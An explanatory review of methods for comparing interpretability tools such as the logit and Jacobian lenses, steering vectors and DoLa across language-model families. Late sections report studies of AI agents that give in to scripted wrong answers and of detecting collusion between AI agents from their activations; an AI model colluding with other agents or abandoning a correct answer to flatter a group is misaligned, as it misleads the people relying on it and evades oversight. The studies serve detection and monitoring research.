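Researchers usually compare layers by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, but different models can do the same processing at different relative depths. In the multiple-choice study by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, the answer's rank jumped 56% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B and 80% of the way through Granite-3.3-2B, so a comparison at 70% depth would compare Llama after its jump with Granite before its jump.

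Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, instead choose layers by how the lens behaves. They apply the Jacobian lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash at layers 19 to 38, where the readings predict the next token better than chance and the top token tends to persist across positions, but the readings haven't yet shifted towards the output. This rule adapts to each model, but it can also hide failures of the lens because it excludes layers that the lens reads badly.

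Researchers usually compare ranks as a share of the vocabulary. The top 0.1% is 32 tokens in Llama 2 and 256 in Gemma 2. This assumes that the extra tokens in a larger vocabulary are as likely as the others to rank above the answer. A cutoff of 256 is too lenient if most of the extra tokens are fragments of Thai or Korean words, which rarely rank above an English answer, but it may be too strict if many are variants of common English words, which can fill the top of the list.

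Words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens cause another problem, because a lens ranks single tokens. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2 in several languages. All 139 of their Chinese words are single tokens, but only 43% of their German words and 13% of their Russian words are. For a split word, they added up the probabilities of every token that can begin it. For "flower", these tokens include "f" and "fl", which also begin "father" and "fly", so the total can overstate the evidence for "flower".

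*LinguaMap* (2026) rebuilds full words from the decoded tokens before it identifies their language. This avoids the overlap between fragments, but the result depends on how well a language identifier handles noisy text from middle layers. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) scores a word's whole token sequence. If that score is the product of the token probabilities, a three-token word with a probability of 50% for each token scores 12.5%, while a one-token word with a probability of 50% scores 50%. A comparison between languages would then partly measure how finely the tokenizer splits their words.

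The same steering strength can be a large change in one model and a small one in another, because the typical length of activations differs between models. Suppose the steering vector has length 2 in both models, so a strength of 5 adds a vector of length 10. If activations at the chosen layer have an average length of 50 in the first model and 400 in the second, the added vector is 20% of the average length in the first and 2.5% in the second. Matching the 20% in the second model would take a strength of 40.

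To compare models, researchers usually measure steering strength relative to the activation's length, but a few outlier dimensions can account for much of that length. Two models can also respond differently to the same relative change because their later layers have different Jacobians. One solution is to calculate a correlation within each model and compare the correlations, since multiplying all of one model's steering effects by a positive constant leaves its correlation unchanged. Bhattarai and Alhanai used this approach when they found that separability predicts steerability in Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama.

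### Differences in architecture and training

The case for using relative steering strength also depends on where a model normalizes. In Llama models, each attention and MLP layer takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input. Doubling both the activation and the steering vector doesn't change the next layer's input, so only their ratio matters. OLMo 2 normalizes each layer's output instead. Its layers receive the residual stream at full size, so the same ratio can have a different effect at different activation lengths.

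The standard advice for the logit lens is to apply the model's final normalization, although the model learned that step only for final activations. Some papers, including *Steering off Course*, leave it out of their formula for the lens. If the code also leaves it out, predictions look more certain for models with longer activation vectors. For example, if two tokens have logits of 1 and 2, their probabilities are 27% and 73%. If the activation vector is ten times as long, the logits are 10 and 20, and the second token's probability is over 99.99%.

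Some models, such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2, use the same matrix for input and output, while Llama 2 uses separate ones. This can differ even within a family, as Qwen 2.5 3B shares the matrix but Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't. When the matrix is shared, the logit lens tends to return the current token in early layers. We can leave that token out of the ranking, but this excludes the correct answer on tasks where the model should repeat it.

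Da Silva and colleagues found that the lens gives one token a probability of nearly 1.0 in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B. They suggest distillation as the cause, since Gemma learned from a larger model's outputs. Another possible cause is that Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which we could test by checking whether that token is the current input token.

Chat training can also change how a model represents information internally. To account for this, researchers can refit the lens on the chat version and give each model the chat template it was trained with. But the models then receive different inputs, so a difference between their results may come from the template. Giving every model the same plain text avoids this problem but puts chat models in an unfamiliar setting.

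### Do multilingual models pass through English?

The claim that models "think in English" is a good test case for comparing model families because researchers have tested it on several of them with much the same method. Wendler and colleagues asked whether Llama 2 uses English as an intermediate step when neither the question nor the answer is in English. Llama 2's training text is 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

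A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", and the model has to write 花 (flower). The researchers applied the logit lens to the last position at each layer and recorded the probabilities of 花 and "flower". Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, which would remove any English stage from the readings.

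In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers, at any of the three model sizes. The probability of the English word, such as "flower", then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it only near the end. In the 80-layer model, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70. When the task was to repeat Chinese words, however, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English.

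Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the activations align with the rows of W_U, relative to how closely those rows align with one another. The value stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, so for most of the network the activations contain much that the lens can't decode. The English readings therefore don't mean that Llama 2 translates everything into English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. They didn't intervene on the activations, so the study can't show whether the model uses the English component.

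The pattern held in Mistral-7B, which served as a check outside the Llama family. It also appeared when Llama 2 translated into Estonian, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai et al., 2025) compared three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, English again dominated until the last layers. Aya-23-8B, trained on a more balanced mix of 23 languages, showed several languages at once in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese when it translated from English to Chinese, though English was still the strongest. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama 2 further trained on Chinese text, Chinese dominated most layers.

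Results from the Chinese model suggest that the dominant language depends more on the training data than on the architecture. But its developers also added 20,000 tokens to the vocabulary, which makes Chinese words easier for the lens to show. Trinley and colleagues plot curves only for translation from English, so some of the English in the lens output may come from the word in the prompt.

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) removed that ambiguity by excluding English as both source and target. English still competed strongly in Llama 2 7B, less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. The target language also rose in earlier layers in Apertus.

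Bayazit and colleagues then moved from single words to open-ended text. Ordinary sentence openings, such as the French "Il a vu un" ("He saw a") in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), are closer to normal use but have no single correct next word to track. The team therefore had the models continue exam questions from their middle layers and used a classifier to identify the language of each continuation. They compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a third method that doesn't decode words, but learns where activations for each language usually lie at a given layer and identifies which language's region a new activation falls into.

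The logit lens showed much more English than the tuned lens or the region method. The disagreement was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still showed a lot of English between 50% and 75% depth, while the region method already favored the language of the question. The methods agreed more closely in Apertus. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of multilingual processing, which is reasonable because an activation can lie among those for French text and still have its largest dot product with an English word. The tuned lens's low English reading is weak evidence against an English stage, for the reason Wendler and colleagues gave.

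*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the logit lens with an intervention, activation patching. When a model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability the lens gave to English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. This seems to reflect a default to writing English more than an English version of the concept, because function words are not translations of the answer. When the model translated into Russian, the total for Cyrillic stayed at 5–10% until layer 23 and jumped to 38% at layer 24. Activation patching found the same two onsets, around layers 16 and 24, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of the lens. However, starting from English prompts may have strengthened the default.

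The evidence for an English stage is good for Llama 2 but weaker for models trained on more balanced data. In newer models, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the method.

### Three interventions on many models

Da Silva and colleagues asked whether interventions that worked in a few models also work in others. None of the three methods they chose uses contrast pairs, so the results don't apply directly to the steering vectors of ActAdd or contrastive activation addition, which are computed from such pairs.

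One of them, DoLa, uses the logit lens to make answers more factual. It takes the final distribution q_L and the lens distribution q_P at whichever earlier layer differs most from it, then scores each reasonably likely token x by

log(q_L(x) / q_P(x))

A token whose probability rises from 10% to 30% scores 1.1, while one whose probability rises from 40% to 45% scores 0.12. DoLa therefore ranks the first token higher, on the assumption that later layers gradually add factual knowledge.

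DoLa's developers reported results only for Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. In the other eight models it stayed the same or fell, by up to 5 points in Qwen 2 72B. (An appendix gives Qwen 2 7B a lower baseline, which would turn its 2-point loss into a gain of the same size.)

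Even the original gain was partly an artifact of the scoring. DoLa's developers had summed these scores over an answer's tokens as if they were log probabilities. Log probabilities are never positive, but these scores were, so longer answers got higher totals, and the longest answer in TruthfulQA is often correct. With proper scoring, Llama 1's improvement on a measure that allows several correct answers shrank from 23 points to 11. Da Silva and colleagues also raised its single-answer accuracy to 32% without comparing layers, by making all the final logits positive and adding 20 to each.

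The explanation given for DoLa's failure elsewhere relies on the logit lens. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through most of the network and rose at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer's predictions does little to separate them. Earlier layers may already encode the facts in a format the lens can't read, so this doesn't prove that the facts appear suddenly. DoLa would fail either way because it uses the same lens.

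The other two methods, task vectors and function vectors, try to replace the examples in a prompt. Given "hot → cold; big → small; fast →", a model infers that it should write an antonym. A task vector is the activation from a prompt like this, and the experimenter uses it to replace the activation in a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts. The experimenter multiplies it by a strength and adds it to the residual stream.

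Da Silva and colleagues tried 11 tasks, covering antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other European languages. They measured how much of a model's accuracy with five examples the vector recovered. The table gives the share of model–task combinations that reached each level:

| Method | 50% recovered | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
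| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The row for the best settings is optimistic because it takes the maximum over eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer, which is 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model, with only 50 test words per task. Yet in about a quarter of the combinations, no setting recovered even half the accuracy the model had with examples. Recovery is measured as a fraction of that accuracy, so a model that is right 10% of the time with examples needs only 5% accuracy to count as half recovered.

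The function vector method depends on a few attention heads carrying the task information. In GPT-J, 2 of 448 heads were enough to recover nearly the full effect on the capitals task. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for the same task had no effect until it included 128 of 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Function vectors and task vectors both need a layer where the vector has an effect, but a few models had no such layer, and the best layer varied widely among the rest. Chat training improved function vectors on average but tended to make task vectors worse, so whether it appears to help or hurt depends on which method is tested.

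Model size explained part of the variation for task vectors, which worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern linked to the number of layers, vocabulary size or type of attention. In OLMo, the only model with suitable checkpoints, the late rise in answer probabilities was already there after 100 billion tokens. This was long before the second stage of pretraining, common in newer models, that they had suspected of causing the rise.

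### Moving a steering vector to another model

Instead of recomputing a steering vector for each model, we can try to translate it with a learned map. We run both models on the same texts, collect pairs of activations, and use least squares to fit

h_B ≈ M h_A + c

where h_A and h_B are activations in models A and B. A steering vector from a contrast pair is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels:

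(M h⁺ + c) − (M h⁻ + c) = M(h⁺ − h⁻) = Mv

Suppose model B works like the toy model, except that it rotates its residual stream by 90 degrees and doubles its length. The steering vector (−1, 1) then becomes (−2, −2). Adding the original (−1, 1) to model B would shift its residual stream in the wrong direction and by half the required distance.

Real models are harder to match. If their tokenizers differ, the token positions don't line up, and we have to pair activations at places both models share, such as the ends of words. Least squares also mainly fits the directions that vary most in the chosen texts, so the mapped vector for a behavior that rarely occurs in them may be too short or point the wrong way. Raising the steering strength corrects only the length.

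Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such maps for patchscopes only between models from the same family. A map that seems to work may just shift every output in the same way, like the affine map in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. Steering removes one possible source of this shift, the constant c, but M could still send many different vectors towards the same generic direction.

Two comparisons would help rule this out. We can compute a vector directly in model B from the same contrast pairs and check whether Mv has a similar effect to that vector. We can also translate vectors for unrelated behaviors, which should not produce the original behavior.

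### Fitting lenses to several families

*Silent Dissent* is one of the more careful comparisons of lenses across families. The researchers ask AI agents questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Scripted agents then all give a wrong answer, such as Rome. When the tested agent gives in and answers "Rome", the researchers check whether its activations still represent Spain, a country nobody has mentioned.

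The layers for each model were chosen on a separate set of development questions and fixed before the test. No intermediate entity appeared in both the development and test questions. Neuronpedia's Jacobian lens for Gemma had been fitted on the base model, so it was refitted on the chat version with 100 Wikipedia sequences.

The score is how often the correct entity ranks in the top 100, minus how often a control entity from another question of the same kind does. If the correct answer, Spain, is in the top 100 in 60% of readings and the control country is in 5%, the score is 0.55. Subtracting the control rate corrects for a lens or vocabulary that ranks all countries highly. However, if every country is always in the top 100, the score is zero even when Spain always ranks first.

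These are the scores for agents that gave in, with their own earlier answer either visible in the conversation or hidden:

| Model | Layers read | Agents that gave in | Score, answer visible | Score, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32, 34–40 of 42 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–23 of 32 | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

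Llama looks like an exception when the answer is visible in the prompt, but hiding the answer removes most of the gap to Qwen3.6-27B. The apparent difference between families therefore depends on a detail of the prompt. Llama was also the only model to use its chat template. Each model answered only questions whose facts it could recall, between 3% and 9% of the pool, so the questions also differed between models.

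The rule for choosing layers also changed between models. The original rule chose layers where the Jacobian lens usually found the intermediate entity. In Qwen3.6-27B, this left only layer 62 of 64, where the logit lens did equally well. The researchers then adopted a new rule, also used for Llama, which required the Jacobian lens to beat the logit lens on the development questions. This makes better test results for the Jacobian lens less informative, though the paper discloses this. The new rule chose layers at 81–86% depth in Qwen3.6-27B and 53–72% in Llama, so the same relative depths would not have suited both models.

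The logit lens scored at most 0.06 in the Qwen and Gemma models on the agents that gave in. But without the top-100 cutoff, it ranked the correct entity above the control about as consistently as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly more consistently in Gemma. So the Jacobian lens's lead in these two models depends on the cutoff.

Being able to read information from a model didn't guarantee that an intervention would work. In exploratory tests, adding the J-lens vector for the correct entity brought agents back to their original answer in both Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though the entity was about as readable in Gemma as in the Qwen models.

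In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) avoid comparing raw counts across models. For each prompt, they count the words about danger or refusal in the Jacobian lens's top 100 tokens, summed over all layers. A model's score is how often a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher count than a randomly chosen safe prompt with alarming wording. If two dangerous prompts have counts of 6 and 8 and two safe ones have 3 and 7, the score is 0.75 because the dangerous prompt has the higher count in three of the four pairs. Every count might double in a model with twice as many layers, but the score would stay the same.

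The score depends partly on architecture, since summing over more layers can average out noise and separate the groups better. The evidence that it works across families is also limited, because five of the six models are versions of Qwen3 and the other is Gemma 2 9B.

An average over model families can hide failures in individual models. Molinari and Bettineschi tried to detect collusion between AI agents by scoring their activations for related words. The average AUROC over four models was 0.745, but the method scored 0.984 on Llama-3.3-70B and did no better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.395. The paper reports both the average and the separate results.

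A table comparing model families should have a row for each model, with the exact version, the prompt format, the number of test questions and a measure of uncertainty. For a lens, it should state which layers the researchers read and how they chose them, which version of the model they fitted the lens on, and whether they applied the final normalization. It should also include the vocabulary size, which tokens count as a match, and a control's score. For steering, it should give the layer, the token positions, the length of the added vector relative to that of the activations it is added to, the model's behavior without steering, and how many settings the researchers tried before choosing the one reported.
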